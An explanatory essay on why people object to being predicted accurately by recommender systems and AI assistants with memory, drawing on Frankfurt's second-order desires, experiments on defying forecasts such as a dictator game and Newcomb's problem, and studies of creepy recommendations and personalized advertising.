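# When users object to being predicted well by recommendation and assistant systems

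## What does it mean to object to being predicted well?

Recommender systems choose a few videos, posts or products to show each person from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions in conversation, and some remember facts about the person from one conversation to the next. Both depend on predicting what someone will click, which option they would choose, or what kind of answer they hope to get. People understandably complain about wrong predictions, but some also complain about accurate ones. "It knows me too well" is an odd complaint about a video app, since the app offered something the person did want to watch.

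### From past behaviour to a predicted click

A recommender starts from a record of behaviour. On YouTube, the record includes the videos a person has watched, the videos they marked "Not interested", and the videos YouTube showed them that they ignored, as well as their searches, subscriptions, likes and dislikes.

That record covers only what the person has already come across. For everything else, the system uses other people's behaviour. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method, collaborative filtering, which assumes that people who have behaved alike so far have similar preferences. In an example from YouTube, people who like certain tennis videos also enjoy jazz, so another viewer who likes those videos may get jazz recommendations without ever having played a jazz video, and without anyone needing to know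 why the two tastes go together.

Next comes a forecast for each candidate item. The social network X published the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026, and heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* describes how the ranking works. A model reads the user's history and estimates, for each post, the probability of each possible reaction: a like, a reply, a long pause over the post, but also a block or a report. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

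score of a post = Σ (weight of a reaction × probability that this user reacts that way)

Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1, a reply 5 and a block −50. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a reply and 0.1% of a block, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. Post B has a 20% chance of a like, 1% of a reply and 0.4% of a block, so it scores 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.05. Post A ranks higher in the feed, although the user is twice as likely to like post B. The system then records whether the user reacts or scrolls past, and uses that in its next predictions.

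Predictive accuracy, meaning how often a forecast of someone's behaviour or judgment is right, always needs a stated target, because a system can be very good at forecasting clicks and poor at forecasting ratings. YouTube at first relied on clicks, but found that people often clicked on a video and left almost at once, so in 2012 it added the time they spent watching. Views immediately fell by 20%. Later the company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it now counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never fill in the survey, so a model predicts the rating they would have given, and the company holds back some real answers from training to test the model. Economists similarly distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people choose, from stated preferences, which people report when asked, and the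 two can disagree.

### How stored facts get into an assistant's answer

Assistant memory is stored information about a user that an AI assistant carries from one conversation to the next. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources can include past chats, a list of saved memories, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. When memory first came out, in 2024, ChatGPT mostly noted something down on a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. Since 2025 a background process has also gone through old chats and put together an updated picture of the user, as OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains. When a question comes in, the system looks for stored facts that seem relevant, and the model writes its answer with those facts at hand. Someone who once mentioned liking Thai food may find it taken into account when they ask what to have for lunch, to use the example in OpenAI's *How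 does “Reference saved memories” work?*

OpenAI also published pairs of answers to the same question, with and without memory. In one pair, the user asked what to buy to use automatic flash metering with "my underwater photography setup". The answer without memory was a general shopping list and a warning that the parts must be compatible. The answer with memory listed the person's camera, housing and two kinds of flash, and recommended one particular trigger. That answer rests on a guess about what this person needs and would want to read, even though it includes no ranked list of probabilities.

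The answers with memory also repeat a lot of what the model remembers about the user. In a plan for a trip to Singapore, the model told the user that they dislike cramped solo seating and called their need for air conditioning "unusually strict". It could have used both facts without mentioning them. Memory can shape an answer without the user seeing it. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may use a person's location or diet to word a web search, and that the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped it.

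An assistant that mentioned the underwater camera in an answer about income tax would have a different fault, over-personalization. This means using personal information in a way that makes a recommendation or answer worse in the user's judgment. A person who complains about this is mostly objecting that the system guessed badly.

### Preferences about preferences

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, draws a distinction that helps make sense of the odder complaint. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt's best-known illustration is a pair of drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to abstain. He wants the desire to abstain to move him to act, but it doesn't. As Rostbøll (2004) explains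 in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, he can say without contradicting himself that he takes the drug against his own will. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, never asks which of his desires should move him. Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who could not stop if he tried but is happy with his craving.

A program that forecast drug purchases would be equally accurate for all three men, because they behave the same way. Only the unwilling addict would have any reason to resent a dealer who always turned up at the right moment.

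Frankfurt adds a refinement. Teaching notes on the paper from Pomona College go through his example of a doctor who wants to feel the craving that his addicted patients feel, so as to understand them, but has no wish to take the drug. The doctor wants to have a desire without wanting it to govern what he does. Frankfurt keeps the term "second-order volition" for the stronger wish, that a desire should be the one that moves the person to act. (Critics ask where the higher desire gets its authority from, a problem that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* sets out.)

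Researchers who study recommenders usually write about preferences instead of desires. A first-order preference is a preference between things, such as one video over another. A second-order preference, or meta-preference as some authors call it, is a preference about one's own preferences. People endorse a desire when they approve of it on reflection, and disendorse it when they disapprove. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who notice racist or sexist instincts in themselves and wish they did not have them. Ashton and Franklin (2022) give milder examples in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. One person enjoys a film but wishes they didn't, which makes it a guilty pleasure, and another dislikes exercise and dislikes that about themselves. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them,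 because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine.

The idea of a second-order preference has to be stretched to cover being predicted. Someone who prefers that a company not guess at the state of their marriage has a preference about what somebody else's model infers about their desires, and about what the company then does with it, rather than a desire about a desire. "Second-order preference" here covers both, since in both cases a person steps back from what they want and evaluates it, or evaluates how others treat it. "Endorse" and "disendorse" can likewise apply to a way a system treats someone.

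### Six things the complaint can be about

Marit, an invented user, opens a video app most evenings. She watches tennis and cello lessons, and after midnight she watches strangers talk about their divorces. One night the top row of her home page includes a video on finding a flat after a separation. She has told nobody that she is thinking of leaving her husband. She watches the video to the end, then four more that play automatically, and the next day she tells a friend that the app knows her too well. The app correctly predicted that she would click and keep watching, so what does she object to?

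The user may object to the system's capacity to predict her at all, whether or not the company ever shows or uses its predictions. In that case, a correct forecast of her next month's viewing would bother her even if no one looked at it and it rested only on answers she had been glad to give. She doesn't want to be that predictable, at least to the company. Of the six complaints, this is the only objection to accuracy itself. Only a worse forecast, or none, would satisfy her, whereas each of the other five complaints has some remedy that could in principle leave the forecast as good as before.

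It is unclear how far a company could satisfy her. On YouTube, a viewer who turns watch history off and has little earlier history gets a home page with a search bar and a menu, but no recommendations. That ends the predictions on that page, but the records of thousands of people with habits like hers remain, and a few clicks might be enough to place her among them again. She could also skip a video she wants to see, precisely because the app put it first. Her motive would be what psychologists call reactance, the urge to reassert a freedom that one feels is under threat, often by doing the opposite of what others expect.

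She may instead object to the data behind the prediction. Perhaps the app drew on her searches, or on the seconds she spent hovering over a thumbnail she never opened. She can't tell why the recommendation appeared, a problem called causal ambiguity. If she had given five stars to ten videos about divorce, the same row of recommendations might not have troubled her. She wants the company to stop using the source. Its predictions may well get worse as a result, but she would have no complaint if the company regained the same accuracy with data she was happy to give. Removing a source can take some work. In ChatGPT, OpenAI stores a saved memory separately from the chat it came from, so a user who wants to remove a fact has to delete the memory, the chat and any file that contains the fact, and disconnect any app that contains it.

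Marit may instead have objected to seeing that row. The display of knowledge is what a recommendation or answer reveals to the user about how much the system knows, and this one revealed that the system had inferred something she had barely admitted to herself. The company could keep its model unchanged and leave the subject off her home page until she searches for it. ChatGPT has a control of this kind, labelled "Don't mention this again", which reduces later references to a piece of information without removing the original source. This would address Marit's objection if she minds the display, but it would be a very poor remedy if she minds the data, because it would hide from her a fact that the company still has.

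A complaint about what the system predicts sounds similar but asks for nearly the opposite. The app predicted what Marit would click at half past midnight, but she would rather it predicted what she will be glad to have watched. She is a milder case of the unwilling addict, because the app correctly identified a desire that she acts on but does not endorse. The engineer who wrote YouTube's account of its recommender admits to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language, and gives this kind of regret as a reason for asking viewers to rate what they watched. Marit therefore wants more prediction, aimed at her considered judgment instead of her impulses. Whether people's clicks differ much from their considered wishes is an empirical question.

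She may also object to how the prediction was used. The app played four more videos because it predicted that she would not get up, and she may feel that it steered her. Franklin and colleagues write that commercial recommenders serve the platform's interest and so aim at clicks, purchases and time on the platform. If she objects to being steered, the company has to stop using its predictions to keep her there. But she might object even to a use that was entirely in her interest, simply because she wanted to choose for herself. In that case, a list of suggestions without automatic play would be enough.

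The app's effect on Marit may show only over time. Two years ago she also watched chess and old films, and now she hardly does. Ashton and Franklin point out that a recommender can get better at predicting its users by making them more predictable, and that it is hard to know from outside whether the system learned more about its users, the users changed, or the system shaped their behaviour to suit its objective. If something like this happened to Marit, the accuracy she complains of comes partly from the narrowing of what she watches. She would want the app to keep showing her a wider range, perhaps with more serendipity, meaning recommendations that are relevant, new to her and unexpected.

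She might also have been happy to change if she had been given a say. People have preferences about how their preferences change, and Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system able to foresee such a change could ask first, somewhat as film ratings warn viewers before a film starts. The mushroom-hater would presumably agree to the change if asked.

Marit could have several of these complaints at once, and she may not know which bothers her most. That makes it hard to respond to her, because fixing one can make another worse. Suppose the company decides that she objects to the target of its predictions, and learns to predict what she will think the next morning about her evening. If she instead objects to its capacity to predict her, the company has made things worse, because it now knows her better.

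## Do people defy a prediction about themselves?

Someone who objects to being predictable can defy a forecast they know about by choosing something else. If people did this even when it meant giving up something they liked, it would be fairly good evidence that accurate prediction itself can bother them, apart from any worry about data or how a company uses a forecast. Several experiments have looked for this behaviour, with conflicting results. In some, people moved away from a forecast, and in others they gave up money to fit one.

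In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) expected people to react to predictions about themselves because of reactance, the urge to reassert a threatened freedom, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced as a concept in 1966. They explain that on a standard economic view a prediction should have no effect, because people who get a wrong forecast know better and can ignore it, while those who get a right one can do what they already intended. A forecast doesn't openly take away any freedom, since a person who hears "you will pick the blue card" can still pick either card. But if they pick the blue one, they may feel a little less sure that they could have done otherwise.

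### Choosing the less attractive option

In 1975 Hannah, Hannah and Wattie gave people a personality test and then had them choose repeatedly between two card designs. Partway through, the experimenters announced that the test had predicted the remaining choices with low, medium or high accuracy. According to Gorny and colleagues, people went against the predictions more often when told the accuracy was medium or high than when told it was low. The experimenters had deceived them about the accuracy, and everyone got the same payment whatever they chose, so all they gave up by going against the test was a slightly more pleasing card. Gorny and colleagues' summary doesn't include percentages or make clear whether people saw which card the test had picked for them each time. The result still suggests that people didn't merely dislike sloppy guesses about themselves, because then they should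 have minded the low-accuracy test most.

The other main report of defiance comes from "Threatening free will", a talk that Rom Schrift, Klaus Wertenbroch, Quentin André and Douglas Frank gave in Munich in 2017. Only summaries of the experiment are available, and they omit the number of participants and the size of the effect. The fullest summary is by André, Carmon and colleagues (2017), in *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers measured what people liked, then told some of them that a computer program could predict their choices from those measurements. These people then chose options they liked less. Others were told that the program could determine how consistent their choices were with their measured preferences, and they stayed with their favourites. When people ranked the options instead of choosing one, being told about predictability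 made no difference.

The ranking result suggests that the announcement did not change anyone's taste. People still knew what they liked best and passed it over only when they had to choose.

The wording result is harder to interpret. Someone whose choices are always consistent with their known preferences is also entirely predictable, so both messages credit the program with much the same ability. If people had objected to that ability, both messages should have put them off. They seem to have objected more to being told they were predictable, which is a complaint about the program displaying its knowledge. But "consistent" is also a compliment, and some people may have stuck with their favourites to deserve it. INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Autonomy Violations and the Coming AI Backlash*, which Wertenbroch and Schrift wrote with two colleagues, describes the difference more cautiously, saying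 that people felt less threatened by "consistent". The article advises companies to change their messages accordingly. That might well stop people from defying a forecast, but it wouldn't help customers who mind that the company can predict their choices.

### A forecast of how much someone will give

Gorny and colleagues used real money and real forecasts. They recruited 754 people from the US and the UK to play an online dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how much of a sum of money to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Here the sum was 200 points, worth £2. Before playing, everyone answered questions about their age, gender, education, work, income, religion and siblings. A program trained on about 15,700 decisions from earlier dictator games used the answers to forecast whether the dictator would give 0 to 50 points, 51 to 100, or more than 100.

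One group read their forecast just before deciding, for example "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points." A second group heard about the program but learned that they would get no forecast. In a third group, whether participants saw a forecast depended on a "human expert", one of three people from an earlier survey who used AI tools at least weekly. Two of these experts had approved the tool, and their participants saw a forecast. The other participants read that their expert had not found the tool helpful and had decided that they would not get one.

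To prove the program wrong, a participant had to give an amount outside the predicted range. Gorny and colleagues measured how far each gift fell outside it, counting gifts below the range as negative. The average was −2.9 percentage points without a forecast and −4.3 with one, a difference small enough to be chance. But participants who saw a forecast straight from the program gave 31.5% of their money, compared with 35.8% for those who saw none, a statistically significant drop. Forecasts that an expert had approved had about the same effect.

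The lower sharing may not have been defiance, because people could give less and still fall within the forecast. Suppose someone meant to give 100 points, read that they would give between 51 and 100, and gave 85. The forecast was still right, and they kept 15 more points, which gave them a reason to give less that had nothing to do with freedom.

The people whose expert withheld the forecast are an even bigger problem for this reading, because they had no forecast to defy and still gave the least, about 29%. The gap between them and the people who saw an approved forecast could be chance, but the gap between them and the second group is probably real. Gorny and colleagues think these people were repaying unkindness with unkindness, even though it was the stranger who received less. These people may also have resented someone else deciding what they could see, which would be reactance, though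 not to a prediction.

A forecast might also make people less generous by discouraging them, which would be closer to resignation than to defiance. André and colleagues cite experiments in which weakening people's belief in free will made them less helpful, apparently because they felt less responsible for what they did. Someone who reads a forecast of their own generosity could likewise feel a little less responsible for what they give, and so give less.

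The best evidence for defiance comes from a questionnaire on reactance that participants filled in after the game. Among the 346 who scored above the median, those who saw the program's forecast moved about 3.6 points further below the predicted range than those who saw none. Lower scorers showed no significant effect. This pattern would fit a minority of touchy people defying the forecast while the rest ignored it, but the same objection applies, because high scorers whose expert had withheld the forecast moved by about 6.5 points without having seen a forecast to defy.

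Participants' reaction in the experiment probably wasn't an objection to the use of their data. They had typed in the information themselves a few minutes earlier, and concern about privacy did not explain the results among the 634 people for whom the researchers measured it.

The forecasts were also rather poor. The program was right about 62% of the time. By the researchers' count, about 70% of the earlier decisions lay in the middle range, so forecasting the middle range for everyone would have been more accurate. Participants heard only that the program was 85.1% more accurate than a random guess, which is easy to misread as 85% accuracy. Gorny and colleagues suspect that a sharper forecast would provoke a stronger reaction, but they did not vary how precise or accurate the forecasts were.

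### What it is worth to feel free

Gorny and colleagues also offer a small model of why a forecast might change a choice. In it, people care about what they get and also about believing that they are free. A person who chooses an amount x has the utility

U = u(x) − αx + v(p)

Here u(x) is the benefit of choosing x, and αx is its cost. The person's belief that they are free rather than determined is p, which lies between 0 and 1. Their satisfaction from that belief is v(p), which increases with p. People in the model can't observe directly whether they are free, so they infer it from their own behaviour. Free people end up far from the forecast more often than determined people, who usually end up close to it.

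Without a forecast, p stays where it was whatever the person does. The last term is then a constant, and they choose the x that makes u(x) − αx largest. Call that choice x*. Now suppose they read a forecast that they will choose exactly x*. By Bayes' rule, their belief after choosing x is

p(free | x) = P(x | free) · p₀ / [P(x | free) · p₀ + P(x | determined) · (1 − p₀)]

where p₀ is the belief they started with. This grows as x moves away from the forecast. The option they liked best now lowers their opinion of their own freedom, and they may prefer another one, although nothing about the options has changed.

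Suppose someone is choosing between two films. Film A is worth 10 to her and film B is worth 8.5. She initially thinks she is equally likely to be free or determined, and she believes a free person follows a forecast half the time and a determined person 90% of the time. A streaming service tells her she will pick film A.

- If she picks A, her belief that she is free falls to 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.36.
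- If she picks B, it rises to 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.83.

Let v(p) = kp, so that k measures how much she cares about being free. Film A then gives her 10 + 0.36k and film B gives her 8.5 + 0.83k. The difference between the two beliefs is 0.476 before rounding, so she defies the forecast when 0.476k is greater than 1.5, or when k exceeds about 3.15. She therefore takes the worse film if going from certainty that she is determined to certainty that she is free is worth more to her than about a third of film A's value.

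If she thinks that a person whose choices are determined follows the forecast only 60% of the time, defying it proves very little, and k has to exceed about 15. At 99%, the threshold drops to about 2.3. This agrees with the 1975 experiment, in which people made more contrary choices when the test was described as accurate. The threshold also depends on the gap between the films. If film B were worth 9.8 instead of 8.5 in the original example, a k of 0.42 would be enough.

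Gorny and colleagues also write that the reaction should be larger in people with a stronger prior belief in their freedom. In the film example, this holds only up to a point. If the viewer starts out 90% sure that she is free, following the forecast still leaves her 83% sure, and the threshold rises to about 10. The people most likely to defy a forecast are those who are unsure whether they are free, because someone with a settled belief can watch what she likes and still believe it.

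Taken literally, the model also fits poorly with the experiment it accompanies. Its forecast is a single amount, but the dictators read a range. A gift of 85 points confirms "between 51 and 100" just as well as a gift of 100 does, so moving within the range should not make anyone feel freer. Under the model, people should either leave the range or keep their gift the same, but on average they changed their gift and stayed within the range.

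A secret forecast has no effect in this model. Neither film gives the viewer a reason to revise p, so she picks film A. This makes secret forecasts useful for testing such systems, because the company can compare its forecast with a choice the forecast did not influence. But the model leaves out Marit's complaint about the company's capacity to predict her, because the people in it would be content with a company that could forecast everything they did, as long as it never told them.

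### Giving up a dollar to fit a forecast

A prediction can affect people who haven't seen it, provided they know that it exists. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) showed this in four studies with 1,305 people. Participants played a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. They could take both boxes or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants did not know the prediction, but they knew that the AI had already made it and that their choice could not change what was in the boxes.

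| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Person takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Person takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more, whatever Box B contains. Yet in Study 1, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when they were told an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel decided the contents. Study 2 repeated the comparison with 601 people and found a wider gap, 42% to 45% with an AI against 15% with a random generator. Some participants first chatted with a language model about an expensive purchase and their attitude to luck. The chat ended with a message that the model knew what they would do next, but it made no difference to their choices. No AI made predictions in any of the studies, and in Study 1 the supposed prediction was always "only Box B".

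A person may give up the certain dollar because they treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted: "if I am the sort of person who takes only Box B, the AI will have noticed, and the box will be full." If they think the AI is right with probability q, Box B alone is worth 3q dollars on average and both boxes are worth 1 + 3(1 − q), so taking only Box B is better when q is above two thirds. Philosophers call this evidential reasoning and still disagree about whether it is sound.

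Participants in Study 2 who faced an AI estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average, without having been given a figure. This was an overestimate, but it was still slightly below two thirds, the level above which evidential reasoning favors taking one box, so even by that reasoning the average participant should have taken both. People who took one box and people who took both gave similar estimates, so belief in the AI's accuracy does not explain who gave up the dollar. Naito and Shirado think the decision also depends on whether people see their final choice as tied to the choice they had expected to make. They used a statistical model to estimate this for whole groups, because each person made only one choice, which was not enough to measure it individually.

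The 41% who seemed to go along with the AI probably include a few people who were trying to defy it, judging by the reasons participants wrote down. One said they had to "suppress my desire for security" and commit to Box B, which is roughly what Naito and Shirado had in mind. But another wrote, "I tried to do the opposite that the AI could predict." This person assumed the AI expected them to be cautious and take the sure dollar, so they left it. If they had guessed the prediction correctly, Box B was empty and they earned nothing.

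Study 3 used made-up situations closer to ordinary life. In one, a company has already decided whether to hire a candidate, based on a prediction of whether the candidate will go to interviews elsewhere. Participants were asked whether the candidate should now make a sacrifice by turning down another interview. Across three such stories, people made the sacrifice more often when there was a prediction, whether it came from an AI (27%) or a human expert (37%), than when there was none (11%).

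In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and saw the forecast and the result after each one. The AI always predicted "only Box B" for half of them and "both boxes" for the other half. Among those predicted to take both boxes, the share who took only Box B fell from roughly half to 31%, while it hardly changed in the other group. Over the five rounds the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its forecasts never changed.

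Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the rise may also have a simpler explanation. The people in the group that produced it found Box B empty every time, so anyone who left the dollar in Box A earned nothing. After a round or two, many took the dollar. On this account, the forecast came true because it had emptied the box, and people didn't need to have faith in the AI. This is a small example of what Ashton and Franklin warned of in recommenders. On a page full of videos about divorce, Marit would have little else to click.

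### Hidden forecasts, rivals and the price of defiance

The most obvious difference between these experiments is that the dictators knew the forecast when they chose, while the participants in Newcomb's problem had to guess it. It is hard to defy a forecast without knowing what it is. Going along with the forecast also meant something different in each experiment. The dictators' money did not depend on it, whereas Naito and Shirado's participants were trying to match the forecast they hoped for, by being the kind of person for whom the AI would have filled the box.

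Study 4 gives some idea of what people do when they can work out the forecast, since the pattern was visible by about the third round. People for whom the AI always predicted "only Box B" could have proved it wrong and earned an extra dollar by taking both boxes. The share taking only Box B stayed at about half, which may mean that those people were never tempted. Participants did not know that the forecasts were fixed, and someone who had just won $3 may have thought it unwise to surprise the AI. Even so, if being predicted bothered people much, more of them would probably have defied the prediction when they could earn money by doing so.

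People's reactions may also depend on who is making the forecast. In *Being Unpredictable Friend or Foe Matters*, Ybarra, Keller and colleagues (2010) prepared students either to compete or to cooperate, then asked them to draw a moth's flight path in what was supposedly a separate study. The competitors drew paths that were more erratic and harder to predict. In a second experiment, students who expected to meet a rival described themselves as harder to predict, less willing to open up and more willing to mislead than those who expected a partner.

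Other work supports this. In an experiment from *The role of predictability in cooperative and competitive joint action*, one person pressed buttons while another tried to respond as fast as possible. The first person's timing was much more predictable when their task was to help the other person than when it was to slow them down. The University of Zurich's *New publication* notice summarises a reanalysis of nine contest experiments with 650 people, in which attackers in particular varied their behaviour from one trial to the next. This makes sense, because a partner can use a prediction about someone to help them, while a rival can use it to beat them.

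This fits Naito and Shirado's results fairly well, because their game rewarded people for being predictable in the right way. It might also explain why a user would welcome forecasts from one company and resent them from another. Jeffrey Sanchez-Burks, one of Ybarra's co-authors, draws that conclusion in the University of Michigan's *Can companies really predict what we like online?* (2010), warning marketers not to show off their predictions unless customers see them as a benevolent partner. The two experiments show that people hide from rivals, but neither involved a company or showed anybody a forecast of their own choice. They also don't establish whether Marit would see a video app as a rival, and her view may change between the first video and the fifth.

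The remaining factor is what people give up by defying a prediction. In the 1975 experiment they gave up almost nothing, and they defied it. In Schrift and colleagues' experiment, defiance meant taking a less enjoyable option, though the summaries don't include how much less enjoyable it was. The dictators could defy a middle forecast cheaply by giving less than predicted, or at greater cost by giving more. To the extent that they moved at all, they gave less. In Study 4, when the AI kept predicting "both boxes", defying it meant going without the only dollar on offer, and fewer people did so each round. These results are roughly what the film example suggests, but the comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments differ in many other ways and none of them varied what people would lose by defying while keeping the forecast the same.

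A viewer who defies a video app's prediction usually gives up little, because the second video on the page is often nearly as good as the first. If people defy predictions anywhere, they should do it there. The company would have trouble noticing, because its records look the same whether a viewer skips a video out of defiance or boredom.

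## When does an accurate recommendation feel creepy?

A viewer can also go along with a prediction and still feel uneasy, as Marit did with the video about finding a flat. People often call such moments creepy. The word is vague, but psychologists and computer scientists have written questionnaires to measure the feeling, and other researchers have tested which recommendations and advertisements put people off. A correct guess seems to unsettle people mostly when they can't tell where it came from, or when they find out and dislike the source.

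### What researchers mean by "creepy"

McAndrew and Koehnke (2016) think creepiness is anxiety caused by ambiguity, such as not knowing whether there is anything to fear. They point out that a mugger with a gun is terrifying, but most people wouldn't call him creepy, because it is obvious what he wants. If so, an accurate recommendation would feel creepy less because it was right than because the person didn't know how the system got it right or what the company intended.

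Langer and König (2018) built a questionnaire around this idea in *Introducing and Testing the Creepiness of Situation Scale (CRoSS)*. Most of their participants watched a video filmed from the point of view of someone whose computer has just frozen. The person starts typing a message to ask a friend for help, but before they can send it, the phone rings. A man who introduces himself as "Chris from Computer Solutions" correctly describes the fault and offers to fix it. Viewers gave very different explanations, including a hacker, a scam and an employer's technical support monitoring its staff. The offer was a very accurate recommendation from an unknown source.

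The questionnaire has ten statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Five measure what Langer and König call emotional creepiness, such as "I felt uneasy during this situation" and "This situation somehow felt threatening." The other five measure creepy ambiguity, such as "During this situation, things were going on that I did not understand." Viewers in the first two studies averaged between 4.4 and 4.7 on each half. Passers-by averaged 2.6 when a stranger approached them in a public place with the same questionnaire, and they gave higher scores at night than by day. The two halves correlate only moderately, at about 0.5, so a person can be puzzled without being very uneasy.

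*Creepy Technology* (Woźniak, Karolus and colleagues, 2021) introduced a shorter scale for first impressions of new devices. Its eight statements cover implied malice ("I think that the designer of this system had immoral intentions"), undesirability ("I would feel uneasy wearing this system in public") and unpredictability ("I don't know what the purpose of the system is"). Scores run from 9 to 63. In a test with 100 people, logging in to a computer by brain waves scored 35 and typing a password scored 22, so a middling score means little without a comparison. People who thought a login method was useful found it about as creepy as others did.

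This second scale fits recommendations rather badly. Its statements about wearing a device in public don't apply to a row of videos, and those about unclear purpose reveal little about Marit, who knows what a video app is for. The statements about the designer's intentions would still apply to her, and could detect a suspicion that the company was exploiting her troubles. Neither questionnaire includes a question about whether a guess was right.

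### Nine imagined recommendations

*How Can They Know That?* (Torkamaan, Barbu and Ziegler, 2019) is the most direct study of creepy recommendations. Its 171 participants imagined nine situations that each ended with an online recommendation, and rated on a five-point scale how much it would creep them out. There were three situations each for films, hotels and health. In one of the three, which tested accuracy, the recommendation exactly matched the person's needs and preferences. In another, which tested causal ambiguity, the person did something sociable, such as chatting about a general topic, and then got a related recommendation. In the third, the recommendation appeared on a different device or platform from the one the person had used. In the film version of this situation, someone searched for a film on a desktop computer and found it a few hours later at the top of their streaming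 app.

| Average creepiness (1 to 5) | Health | Hotels | Films | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear why it appeared | 3.71 | 3.73 | 3.47 | 3.64 |
| Exact match | 3.35 | 2.61 | 2.64 | 2.86 |
| Different device or platform | 2.84 | 2.63 | 2.54 | 2.67 |
| All situations | 3.30 | 2.99 | 2.88 | |

People minded causal ambiguity most, by a clear margin, whatever the subject. An exact match scored 2.86 overall, slightly below the midpoint of 3, but the score varied by subject. People minded an exact match for a film or a hotel about as little as they minded seeing a recommendation move from one device to another, but an exact match about health scored well above the midpoint.

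The high score for causal ambiguity is hard to interpret because it may reflect suspicion of surveillance rather than ambiguity itself. Someone who talks about a subject over dinner and then sees a recommendation for it may well suspect that their phone was listening. They would then be objecting to how the data was obtained, and being certain of the eavesdropping might upset them more than being unsure. Separating the effect of ambiguity from that of suspected eavesdropping would require a situation that was just as puzzling but gave no hint of surveillance.

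Participants also rated imagined events. People may be poor judges of how they would feel about a recommendation they have only read about, particularly just after being asked to recall one that made them anxious or creeped them out. Torkamaan and colleagues also discarded 153 of the 324 responses (47%) because people hadn't finished, had failed attention checks or had answered implausibly fast. That was probably better than keeping careless answers, but it left a fairly small group of unusually patient respondents.

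Some people said they had felt creeped out by recommendations that matched their tastes perfectly. Others described recommendations based on a search they had forgotten making, or on something they had already bought. The ones based on purchases weren't good predictions, because the need had passed, so a system doesn't have to be accurate to be creepy.

People also rated how a creepy recommendation would change their attitudes, with 3 meaning no change. Their impression of the platform fell to 2.66 and of the brand to 2.77. Their willingness to buy the product if it was exactly what they needed stayed about the same, at 3.09. The largest increases were in their wish to know how the platform used their data (4.11) and to decide whether to receive such recommendations at all (3.99). Marit reacted in much the same way.

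### When an advertisement shows what it knows

Advertisers have a financial interest in knowing when personal detail puts customers off, and advertising research has produced more experiments on this than recommender research has. In one study, the marketing professor Tiffany Barnett White and three colleagues showed undergraduates promotional e-mails with varying amounts of information about them, from a name and home town to their tastes in reading or cooking. One message that lowered the response, quoted in Chief Marketer's *The legend of how because ruined a mailing*, addressed the reader as "an action movie fan" and suggested joining others in San Francisco.

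The students had supplied the information themselves, and it was presumably correct. The University of Illinois' *Personal information in e-mail marketing can backfire, study indicates* reports that the amount of detail made no difference when the offer was valuable and the e-mail explained how it related to the person. More detail did harm when the e-mail offered little and didn't explain the connection. For example, it isn't obvious why liking action films should make someone want to go to San Francisco. The students seem to have resented a display of knowledge that didn't benefit them, which makes this partly a case of over-personalization and partly one of reactance.

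How a company collects people's information matters too. In three experiments reported in *Unraveling the personalization paradox* (Aguirre, Mahr and colleagues, 2015), people said they would be more likely to click on a more personalized advertisement if the company had collected their data openly. This did not happen when the company had collected the data covertly, because the advertisement then made them feel vulnerable. Clicks also dropped sharply in a small field study on Facebook and in records from a real campaign when customers realized that a company had taken their information without consent. The negative effect was weaker when the advertisement appeared on a website that people trusted, or carried an icon with information about how the company used their data.

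Aguirre and colleagues also mention the clothing retailer Urban Outfitters, which rearranged its website according to each visitor's gender. Customers noticed and complained that the company was getting too close, and the retailer soon dropped the practice. Guessing someone's gender is a modest prediction, but customers objected because the company had used information about them without asking.

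*Online Display Advertising* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011) uses far more data, from 2,892 advertising campaigns. In each campaign, a random selection of visitors to a website saw the advertisement. Visitors who saw it and those who did not then reported in a survey how likely they were to buy the product. Some advertisements matched the subject of the page, such as an advertisement for a cruise on a travel site. Some were obtrusive, for instance because they popped up, took over the screen or played sound. The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in the share of people who said they were very likely to buy, calculated from the published coefficients.

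| Advertisement | All products | Over-the-counter medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, on an unrelated page | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Plain, on a related page | +1.4 | +3.8 |
| Obtrusive, on an unrelated page | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Obtrusive, on a related page | +0.7 | −2.4 |

Advertisements did better when they matched the page or were obtrusive, but those that did both did worse than those that did only one. The contrast was largest for medicines. On a page about health, an unobtrusive advertisement for a remedy did very well, while an obtrusive one seems to have put people off buying. Goldfarb and Tucker attribute this to privacy concerns, partly because the negative effect of combining the two was about twice as large among people who refused to state their income. A published commentary, *When Is Less More, and How Much More?*, calls the evidence for that explanation preliminary.

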